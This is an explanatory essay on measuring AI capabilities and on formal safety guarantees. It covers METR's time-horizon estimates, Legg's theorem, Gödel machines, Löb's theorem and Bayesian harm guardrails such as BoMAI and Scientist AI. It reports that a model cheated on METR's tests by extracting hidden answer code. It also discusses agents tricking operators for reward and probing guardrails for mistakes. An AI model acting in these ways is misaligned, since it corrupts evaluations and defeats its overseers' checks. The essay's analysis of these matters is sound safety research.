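In May 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes. Suppose the five longest tasks in a test each take a person 16 hours, and a model completes all five. With $\beta$ equal to 1, the chance of this is about 5% if the model's horizon is 20 hours, 68% if it is 200 hours and 96% if it is 2,000 hours. The result is evidence against a horizon of 20 hours, but it barely distinguishes 200 hours from 2,000 and sets no upper limit.

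METR had already met this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not put a clear upper limit on its ability (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the interval is also wide because there are few very long tasks and METR has more often guessed how long these take people instead of measuring it.

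The method of analysis matters more when data are scarce. Regularisation, for example, pulls estimates towards default values, much as a Bayesian prior does, and has the most influence where there are the fewest data. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its regularisation had reduced its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Estimates for weaker models seem more stable. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

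### Cheating on the test

A more serious difficulty arose in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

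| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure is close to Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest is nearly seven full-time working weeks. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart showed, the choice of scoring method makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

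Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt about goals therefore also affects the measurement of skill. A customer who wants working software should count a cheat as a failure. But a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task honestly, so the usual method of counting cheats as failures may understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes measures how well the model gets passing marks, which is a different skill. Discarding them removes most of the evidence about long tasks, which is why the interval for that method is so wide. METR adds that a model's instructions can change how often it cheats.

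METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This is a reasonable judgement, but a trend would give the same answer for a model that really had jumped ahead, so it can't rule that out. (OpenAI reviewed the report before publication under a confidentiality agreement. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

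### Forecasting the next model

People also use time horizons to forecast what future models will do. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. By 5 March, after an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she thought these forecasts were much too conservative, although she didn't take that estimate literally.

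METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is near the top of the range that Cotra thought likely in January. The trend correctly indicated rapid growth, but Cotra, a METR researcher who knew it well, still set her central forecast too low.

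The models were weaker on some of the added tasks. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning (training by reward) has improved coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to work without a clear measure of success.

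### From test tasks to real work

Witkin argues that METR's original tasks are too artificial for us to learn much from them about the effects of AI on real work. He quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer scores every task, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or carry heavy penalties for mistakes. The lack of heavy penalties is especially important for safety, because a good record on tasks where mistakes do little harm is weak evidence of how a system will perform where one mistake would be a disaster.

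OpenAI's records of its own research provide a comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success still falls with task length, so Witkin is too dismissive of the basic idea. But the agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while the best models' horizon on METR's tasks was about a week. The comparison is rough, because the figures are OpenAI's estimates and the agents in its records may not all have used its best model.

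Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is widening. He says that at 80% reliability, the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the gap partly to benchmarks' bias towards tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

The measured rate of progress may depend heavily on the reliability level chosen. Fitting METR's type of curve to the percentages in the table, with 3 and 6 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 54 minutes in March to 141 minutes in October, doubling every five months. That is not far from METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Two groups of tasks can't support a precise curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data.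 But the calculation shows how agents could improve quickly on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, so both METR's trend and Naam's complaint could be right.

Task length also doesn't account for differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. A manager who knew only how long a task would take a person could be badly wrong about an agent's chances. Success records for each kind of work would improve the forecast, but there are none for kinds of tasks that nobody has yet given to an AI.

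## What can be proved about a powerful predictor: Legg's theorem and the Gödel machine

A mathematical proof can cover tasks that nobody has tried, unlike a record of past results. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg showed that if a predictor can run on a computer and can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, it must itself be complex. He also showed that beyond some level of complexity, nobody can prove that any particular program is such a predictor. Both results hold even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

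In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that reads the binary digits so far, predicts the next one, and always halts. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, even if nobody can tell when the last one will come. The sequences considered are those that some program can print, and the description length $K(\omega)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence $\omega$.

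### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

Take any predictor $p$ and build a sequence by always printing the opposite of what $p$ predicts:

$$x_{n+1}=1-p(x_1\ldots x_n)$$

If $p$ guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit, it gets every digit of 101010… wrong. A slightly better predictor would learn this sequence, but there is another sequence, built from the opposites of its own guesses, on which it gets every digit wrong.

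A program can print the opposite sequence by running $p$ and flipping each answer. It therefore needs only a few more bits than $p$ does:

$$K(\omega)\le K(p)+c$$

Here $c$ is the length of the flipping instructions, which is the same for every predictor. Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor, because the program can print whichever digit the predictor is less likely to guess, as in the argument about speed priors. The predictor then does hardly better than a coin toss. This argument fails for Solomonoff's predictor only because no program can compute that predictor, so no program can print the opposite of its guesses.

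### Why powerful predictors are complex

Suppose $p$ learns every sequence with a description length of at most $n$ bits. It doesn't learn its opposite sequence, so that sequence must take more than $n$ bits to describe. The sequence takes at most $c$ bits more to describe than $p$ does, so $K(p)>n-c$. If $c$ is 50, a predictor that learns every sequence of up to 1,000 bits takes more than 950 bits to describe.

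Such predictors do exist. Legg builds one from a number $h$, which is how many programs of at most $n$ bits go on printing digits forever. To predict the digit that follows the first $k$, the predictor takes three steps:

1. It runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel.
2. It waits until $h$ of them have each printed $k+1$ digits.
3. It finds one whose first $k$ digits match the data and gives that program's next digit as its prediction.

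Once $k$ is large enough, only the $h$ endless programs print that many digits, and the data are long enough to tell their sequences apart. From then on, the predictor predicts every sequence in the class correctly. Nearly all of the predictor's length is used to encode $h$, which takes up to about 1,020 bits when $n$ is 1,000.

The difficulty is finding $h$. If the programmer sets it too high, the predictor eventually waits forever, but if it is too low, the predictor may stop waiting before a slow program has printed the digit the predictor needs.

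### Why the proof doesn't exist

Legg's last step uses a program that searches for proofs in a consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for mathematics that doesn't lead to a contradiction. The program goes through the system's proofs until it finds one showing that some program learns all sequences of up to $n$ bits, and then prints that program.

Suppose the formal system and the search instructions take 900 bits, and $n$ is 1,000, which takes about 18 more bits to write. If the search succeeded, these 918 bits would fully describe the predictor it printed. But describing any such predictor takes more than 950 bits, so the search can't succeed. The formal system therefore can't prove that any program has the property, even though infinitely many do. The same holds for every larger $n$, because $n$ grows much faster than the number of bits needed to write it.

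The 900 and the 50 are only illustrative, but Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 bits, or only 125 bytes, for reasonable choices of formal system and computer. Adding axioms can raise the limit, but only by about as many bits as it takes to write them. Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends this to agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict which actions will bring reward.

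### What the theorem leaves open

A simple predictor can still learn very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with 10,000 random digits and continues with 0s forever.

More importantly, Legg proves that one short program learns every sequence that anyone could compute in practice. After $n$ digits it runs every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps, and it predicts with the first one that matches the data. It learns any sequence for which some program prints the first $n$ digits in fewer than $2^n$ steps, at least from some $n$ onwards. For the first 100 digits this allows about 10³⁰ steps. So the unprovable cases all involve sequences that take an absurd amount of computation to produce. (The short program is absurdly slow too, with up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for its prediction after 100 digits.)

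The theorem also covers only one property, the ability to learn everything up to a given complexity. A program that contains a directory of a million random telephone numbers is far more complex than 1,000 bits, yet we can easily prove that it always finishes and returns the number stored under a name. In his abstract, Legg claims a limit on the mathematical analysis of "intelligent systems in general", which is more than he proves. He shows that nobody can certify the most general kind of power, which does not rule out proofs about what a powerful system will never do.

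### Legg's argument against provable Friendliness

In a 2006 blog post, Legg also sketched an argument that nobody could prove an AI Friendly. *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a 2016 post by the blogger Artir, reports that the sketch turned out not to be solid. A commenter on Artir's post interprets the sketch's main step as the claim that proving an AI both powerful and safe requires proving it powerful, which results like Gödel's rule out. The commenter replies that one could assume the AI is powerful and prove only that, if so, it is safe.

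This reply is correct, and sometimes a proof doesn't need the "if" either. Suppose a program chooses drug doses, and a gate replaces every dose above 100 milligrams with zero. One can prove, without knowing anything about the program, that no dose above 100 milligrams will get through. But the proof doesn't show that 100 milligrams is safe for a particular patient, and for most of what people would want from an AGI, nobody can list the outputs to block. The main difficulty is expressing safety as a property of a program, and Legg's theorem has no bearing on that.

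Artir still saw a big gap between theorems about simple agents and a proof about a full AGI. The commenter suggested settling for the kind of confidence people have that a laptop won't burst into flames. Artir compared this to designing a bridge for 1.5 times the expected load, but doubted that a safety margin in an AI's goals would last if the AI could rewrite them. (Artir later became more optimistic.)

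Legg's other objection was strategic. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a post, written before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, in which he argues that betting on one highly constrained design "spells almost certain failure" and that it would be better to fund several promising teams and drop those that make no progress. This objection stands even though his sketch of a proof failed, because a design that is provable in principle can still be finished later than one that nobody has proved anything about.

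### Writing the program and the proof together

Legg's theorem is about one kind of predictor, but an older result applies to programs in general. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "fire". For any program $q$, we could write a new one that runs $q$ silently and prints "fire" if $q$ finishes. Checking the new program would then determine whether $q$ finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this for every $q$, so no such checker exists. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended the argument to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

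A checker that may return "don't know" avoids this problem, and programmers can restrict themselves to programs that pass it. For example, a programming language can require programmers to state how many times each loop will run before it starts. Every program in that language finishes, but some useful programs can't be written in it. Programmers can also write a proof alongside the program. A computer can check a finished proof even when no mechanical method would have found it in a reasonable time.

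This standard answer to arguments from undecidability is a good one, but Legg's predictor is an exception. Anyone who knew $h$ could write the program in a few lines, but for large $n$ no proof can establish the value of $h$, because such a proof would also show that the predictor works.

In its technical research agenda, MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) describes program verification as crucial for extremely reliable programs, but leaves it to the many researchers already working on it. Ordinary verification deals with programs whose code doesn't change, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code would have to produce new proofs as it did so.

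### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber designed a machine to do this in 2003, in *Gödel Machines*. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher tries out programs that print proofs, dividing its time among them much as Levin search does. When it proves that a rewrite of the machine's code would be useful, the machine carries out the rewrite. A rewrite can change any part of the code, including the searcher. (AIXItl's proof search, in contrast, is fixed.)

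All the proofs start from axioms that the designers supply. In *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, Schmidhuber lists what those axioms describe.

| Subject of the axioms | Example | How they could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A memory cell keeps its value until the program changes it | A fault flips a bit |
| Initial software | The complete code, including the proof searcher | The installed copy contains an error |
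| Environment | The probability of each response to an action | The world behaves differently |
| Goal | Expected total future reward | The formula leaves out something people care about |

Before a rewrite, the searcher has to prove from these axioms that

$$E[U\mid\text{rewrite now}]\;>\;E[U\mid\text{keep searching}]$$

where $U$ is the total value the machine will achieve by its goal. Beating the present software is therefore not enough. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour while it searches. One rewrite would remove the searcher and raise this to 12 points an hour, for a total of 12,000. But suppose another 100 hours of searching has a 50% chance of finding a rewrite that earns 20 points an hour, and that otherwise the machine can still make the first rewrite. Searching on is then worth 15,400 points on average, so the machine should wait. If the chance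 were below about 3%, it should rewrite itself at once and never search again.

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in this sense. The machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, because it makes a rewrite only after proving that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. To prove the inequality, the searcher has to establish the value of its own future searching, which may be harder than any problem the machine was built to solve. If it never finds a proof, the initial solver keeps running unchanged. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber writes that if no provably useful and globally optimal rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. This holds only for provable rewrites, and people often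 improve software without proving that the changes help.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the axioms. If they give the wrong probabilities for the environment, a rewrite that is provably better under them can make the results worse, so misspecification is as much of a problem here as for any Bayesian reasoner. The goal is relatively secure, because the machine evaluates each rewrite by its present goal, and a rewrite that replaced the goal would usually score badly. But this would also protect a goal that the designers had specified wrongly.

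In *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), Goertzel thought that nobody was ever likely to build a Gödel machine. He suggested a related machine that would pursue its goal while keeping it simple for others to estimate, from the available evidence, how well it would succeed. Designers could require that an educated person be able to follow the estimate. This would replace proof with statistical evidence. Goertzel left open how to measure simplicity and how to weigh it against the goal.

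### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

A Gödel machine might replace itself with a faster version that also relies on proofs. *Tiling Agents* describes the general pattern, in which an agent builds similar or better versions of itself, which then do the same. The agent needs a reason to trust what its successors will prove, and a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes that trust hard to justify.

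Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, so it needs a general argument: the successor will act only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe, and whatever $T$ proves is true, so the action will be safe.

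The second premise is the obstacle. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem states that

$$\text{if }T\text{ proves }\;\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,\quad\text{then }T\text{ proves }\varphi$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that $T$ can prove safe anyway. The agent can accept its successor's judgement only where the agent could have reached the same conclusion itself, which defeats the purpose of building a better successor.

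The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, and let $T'$ be $T$ with the added axiom that $\varphi$ is false. Then $T'$ proves that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$. But $T$ fails to prove $\varphi$ exactly when $T'$ is consistent, so $T'$ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, $T'$ is inconsistent, and therefore $T$ proves $\varphi$.

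An agent can get around this obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system, whose proofs $T$ can show to be reliable. Each generation then has to use a weaker system than the last, even though successors were supposed to improve. If the first agent starts 100 levels up, the levels run out after 100 generations.

A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests checking the successor's rule instead of its conclusions. The agent would only have to show that the successor never acts without a proof of safety in $T$ and never builds a successor that lacks these restrictions. This is an invariant of the kind Wilson wanted in 2005, and proving it doesn't require $T$ to prove its own soundness. People who trust $T$ can conclude that the whole line of successors is safe, even though the agent can't prove this. The commenter acknowledges that no successor can ever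 improve its logic under this scheme.

Another approach is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results about such preservation for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. But small doubts still add up over many rewrites, which was the main reason for wanting a proof.

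Löb's theorem can also help prove that two programs will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a program cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will, and it meets an identical copy. Let $\varphi$ be "the copy cooperates". Since the programs are identical, a proof of $\varphi$ would make both cooperate, so $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves $\varphi$, and both programs cooperate. The commenter on Artir's post cited MIRI's work on such agents as evidence that people can prove useful things about very powerful reasoners. The original result assumed agents that no computer can run, but later work made them computable.

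### Self-improvement by testing

Researchers who now build self-improving systems have mostly given up on proof. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that no version of Schmidhuber's idea was feasible until LLMs could write and revise code well, and that later systems used experiments instead of proof.

The best-known is *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). It keeps an archive of coding agents and repeatedly chooses some of them as parents. Each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent, and tests on coding tasks show whether the change helped. Modifying its own code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. The agents can't change the process that chooses parents and maintains the archive.

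In *Hyperagents* (2026), the system can also edit the procedure that proposes and applies modifications. The experiments compare the full system with the original Darwin Gödel Machine, a version in which this procedure is fixed, and a version without an archive, in which each new agent replaces its parent. These comparisons can show how much each part contributes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that systems that can edit this procedure have improved across several domains.

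An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Suppose agent A solves 50% of the test tasks and its descendants average 45%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 55%. A system that picks parents by their own scores chooses A, although B's descendants do better. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's whole line of descendants. This measure is closer than an agent's own score to Schmidhuber's inequality, which counts all the future consequences of a rewrite, but it is an unproved estimate. The survey also covers Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools during a software task.

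A new agent can outscore its parent by luck. If 100 new agents are no better than a parent that solves half of all tasks, and each takes a test of 50 tasks, the best of them will score about two thirds by chance. Retesting that agent on fresh tasks would show that it is no better than its parent, but only at the ability those tasks measure. A rewrite that raises the coding score and also disables a safeguard will look like an improvement unless some test covers the safeguard.

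Tests for rare failures need many trials, and they have to start again after every rewrite because a rewrite can change anything. Proving an invariant once would cover every version, but nobody has such a proof for an agent built on an LLM.

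## Bounding the chance of harm with a Bayesian model: proposals from 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, several researchers have looked for a way to calculate a limit on how likely an AI is to cause harm, as a form of assurance between a proof and a test. Their designs derive the limit from a Bayesian reasoner that prefers simple or economical hypotheses, so it depends on how well a real machine can approximate that reasoner.

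### An agent in a sealed room

Hutter had warned that an intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating the people who provide it. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) describe BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that should eventually have no reason to seek power over anyone outside its room.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. It acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps and maximizes only the current episode's reward. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the remaining steps earn nothing. By the time BoMAI's words can affect the outside world, the episode's reward is already settled, so gaining power outside the room cannot increase that reward.

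BoMAI still has to learn that this is so. Suppose it considers one model in which the reward is the number the operator types, and another in which the reward is the number in a certain memory cell, which someone outside could later alter. The models make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the cell, so ordinary experience cannot favour the first. An agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into arranging the tampering.

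Cohen and colleagues therefore put the preference into the prior. Each model is a program that may use unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ memory cells during one. Its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world changes during the episode and affects the reward should need extra cells to track those changes. If it needs 20 more cells than the true model, its relative weight falls by a factor of about a million when $\beta$ is 1/2, and by a factor of 10²⁰ when $\beta$ is 1/10.

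BoMAI plans with the single most probable model instead of the Bayesian mixture. In the theorem, a model is benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches one.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the true environment is in the hypothesis class and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The first assumption requires an enormous class, which makes the agent far from practical, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. For the second, they report that successful programs on a public set of learning tasks used more memory in larger environments. This evidence is suggestive at best, because those programs were not models of a room and the world around it. The design also assumes that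 no information leaks from the room and that nobody tampers with the computer.

A small $\beta$ slows learning. If the true model uses 1,000 cells of memory, lowering $\beta$ from one half to one tenth means it needs about 2,300 more bits of evidence to become more probable than a model that uses almost no memory. The theorem doesn't bound when the last dangerous model stops being the most probable. Cohen and colleagues have an intuition, but no proof, that BoMAI will be harmless from the start, because it should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

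BoMAI explores more cautiously than the agents that try things for themselves. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets a human mentor, who knows which mistakes to avoid, choose the actions for a whole episode. It does this less and less often, and its reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get.

The reward still depends on what convinces the operator. If someone asks for a cancer treatment, BoMAI has an incentive to propose one that looks good, whether or not it works. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure safe enough to fix by trial and error, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the proposal. Trial and error seems too risky for advice that could do serious damage the first time someone follows it.

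Little of the theorem holds when the posterior is approximate. A practical search finds the best model among those it has tried. If that model isn't benign and the search has missed the true one, BoMAI will act on the model it found, however small that model's weight would be in the exact posterior.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Planning with one model is risky if a slightly less probable model predicts a disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses many theories to estimate an action's chance of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

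Suppose three theories fit the data so far, and an agent proposes an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The Bayesian mixture gives a 2.6% chance of harm. A more cautious guardrail uses the highest estimate from any theory that is plausible enough. If a theory needs a posterior of at least 10% to count, the highest estimate is 2%, which is lower than the mixture's. If it needs only 1%, the highest estimate is 40%. A guardrail that blocks actions with an estimated chance of harm above 5% would block this one only if it used the 1% threshold.

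The theorem shows how low the cutoff has to be. Let $w^*$ be the prior weight of the true theory $\tau^*$, and let $\delta$ be the chance of failure that the user will accept. If the cutoff $\alpha$ is below $\delta w^*$, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(H\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T_\alpha}P(H\mid x,\tau,D)$$

at every step. $H$ is the harm, $x$ is the proposed action and its context, $D$ is the data, and $\mathcal T_\alpha$ is the set of theories that pass the cutoff. (The exact rule compares each theory's posterior with the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones, which makes no difference in the example.)

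The proof relies on the fact that, when the data come from the true theory, the chance that its posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. Otherwise one could make money on average by betting against a true theory. So the true theory probably stays in the set, and when it does, the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true one.

If the three theories started out equally likely, a 1% cutoff gives about a 97% guarantee and a 10% cutoff only about 70%. With an Occam prior, the cutoff has to be far lower, about 8 × 10⁻³³ for a true theory of 100 bits and a 1% chance of failure.

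A cutoff that low lets in some very strange theories. For example, a theory might match the truth on everything seen so far but add that an untried action will destroy a city. If the addition takes 50 bits to describe, the theory's posterior is about 10⁻¹⁵ of the truth's, which is well above the cutoff. While the true theory holds nearly all the posterior weight, any such addition of up to about 106 bits passes. The guardrail could therefore block almost every untried action, like AIXI with a dogmatic prior. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

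They also prove a bound for independent data, in which the guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. In the example, that is theory C. With enough data, the chosen theory's estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm, but the theorem doesn't determine how much data is enough. An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because they depend on its earlier actions.

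### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the 2024 guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose one of ten actions for a reward. A reward above a set threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. The agent had to learn which of ten features raised the reward, and the 1,024 possible answers were few enough to compute the posterior exactly.

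With a low cutoff, the cautious guardrail blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a cutoff near one, it blocked very little and explosions were common. At intermediate cutoffs, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the simple average.

The bound held more often than the theorem required, but with a high cutoff, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. Its overall record was good because it overestimated the risk of safer actions.

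The experiment also shows why limiting the risk of each action isn't enough. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion over the maximum of 25 steps is about 93%.

### When the posterior is approximate

No one can compute an exact posterior over realistic theories of the world. Suppose a neural network gives theory C a posterior of 0.5% instead of 5% and adds the other 4.5 percentage points to theory A.

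| Method | Exact posterior | Approximate posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all theories | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Worst theory with at least 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Worst theory with at least 1% | 40% | 2% |

The method that gave the most protection now misses the danger completely. Variational inference tends to make this kind of mistake.

If someone could prove that the network never assigns a theory less than a tenth of its exact posterior, lowering the cutoff tenfold would restore the guarantee. But even approximating posteriors to within a constant factor is NP-hard in general, so such a proof would have to rely on special structure in the problem. Without such a proof, the theorem describes what the guardrail should compute but doesn't limit the chance of harm.

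The agent may also look for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one in 10,000 harmful plans, an agent that tries 10,000 such plans at random has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that learns where the errors are would need far fewer attempts, as the attacks on KataGo showed. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI to provide the theories and probabilities the guardrail needs. It would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. People could use it for research or to check the actions of other AI systems.

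Scientist AI's world model generates theories that explain the data and weights them using an Occam prior and Bayes' rule. Its inference machine is a neural network trained to answer questions as the weighted mixture of those theories would. The network can train on synthetic data from the world model, much as a program that has the rules of Go can learn by playing itself. More computing should therefore bring its answers closer to the mixture's, even without new real data.

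Bengio and colleagues fear the reverse from AI agents trained by reward, which may become better at deception as they become more capable. However, convergence with unlimited computing doesn't bound the error at any particular size. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to a visually impaired person's search for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can guess where to look but can never be sure that they have found every mountain. A theory that the search has missed contributes nothing to the estimated risk.

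As a partial remedy, they propose giving the system every existing human theory as a candidate, so that it doesn't miss ideas people have already had. They suggest using confidence intervals to account for smaller errors in the theories it has found. If the estimated chance of harm is 1% but could plausibly be 4%, the guardrail should use the 4% figure. This works only if the intervals are reliable for the action being evaluated, even when that action is unlike any in training.

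At the time of the proposal, researchers had tried these methods only on theories that covered narrow subjects and were short enough for a fairly small network to generate. The research plan included scaling the methods up.

### Errors that would have to work together

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat approximation differently in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They accept that the network will make errors but argue that those errors are unlikely to combine into a harmful plan. Several of them work at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI.

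The training data present a measurement as a fact, but they present a sentence from a web page only as something a certain source wrote on a certain date. The predictor then has to explain why people write what they do, which may involve their beliefs, motives or lies, but it doesn't have to imitate them. A user can ask it whether a claim is true instead of what someone would say about it.

Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Suppose a marker moves left or right along a line, and a published forecast influences each step. If the prior is symmetric between left and right, a predictor that respects this symmetry can't draw the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would also have to draw it towards −5. It could still hold the marker at 0, so the symmetry rules out some kinds of steering but not all.

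The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\;\le\;C\times R$$

Untrained networks with random parameters can be grouped by how well they do on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

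Nobody has measured $C$ or $R$ for a realistic system. The theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, so the safety case depends on their reasons for thinking that $C$ and $R$ are small. Sampling random networks to measure $R$ would not work for accurate predictors, because a network that answers 1,000 yes/no questions at random has less than a 10⁻¹⁵⁰ chance of getting 900 right.

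The case for a small $R$ is that a complicated harmful plan requires many mistakes that fit together. If a plan gets through only when the guardrail makes 50 particular errors, each with an independent chance of 1%, the probability that it gets through is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause, and if one misunderstood concept produces all 50, the probability is 1%. The case for a small $C$ is that we have no reason to expect training to favour harmful errors. This is plausible, but training can favour a pattern by accident, as KataGo's weakness suggests.

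The theorem doesn't cover misuse, questions designed to fool the predictor, or harm that takes only a few ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer about a poisonous chemical. It also measures danger against the exact posterior rather than the truth. If the data don't show that a chemical is poisonous, the exact posterior won't reflect the danger, and the predictor won't count as dangerous.

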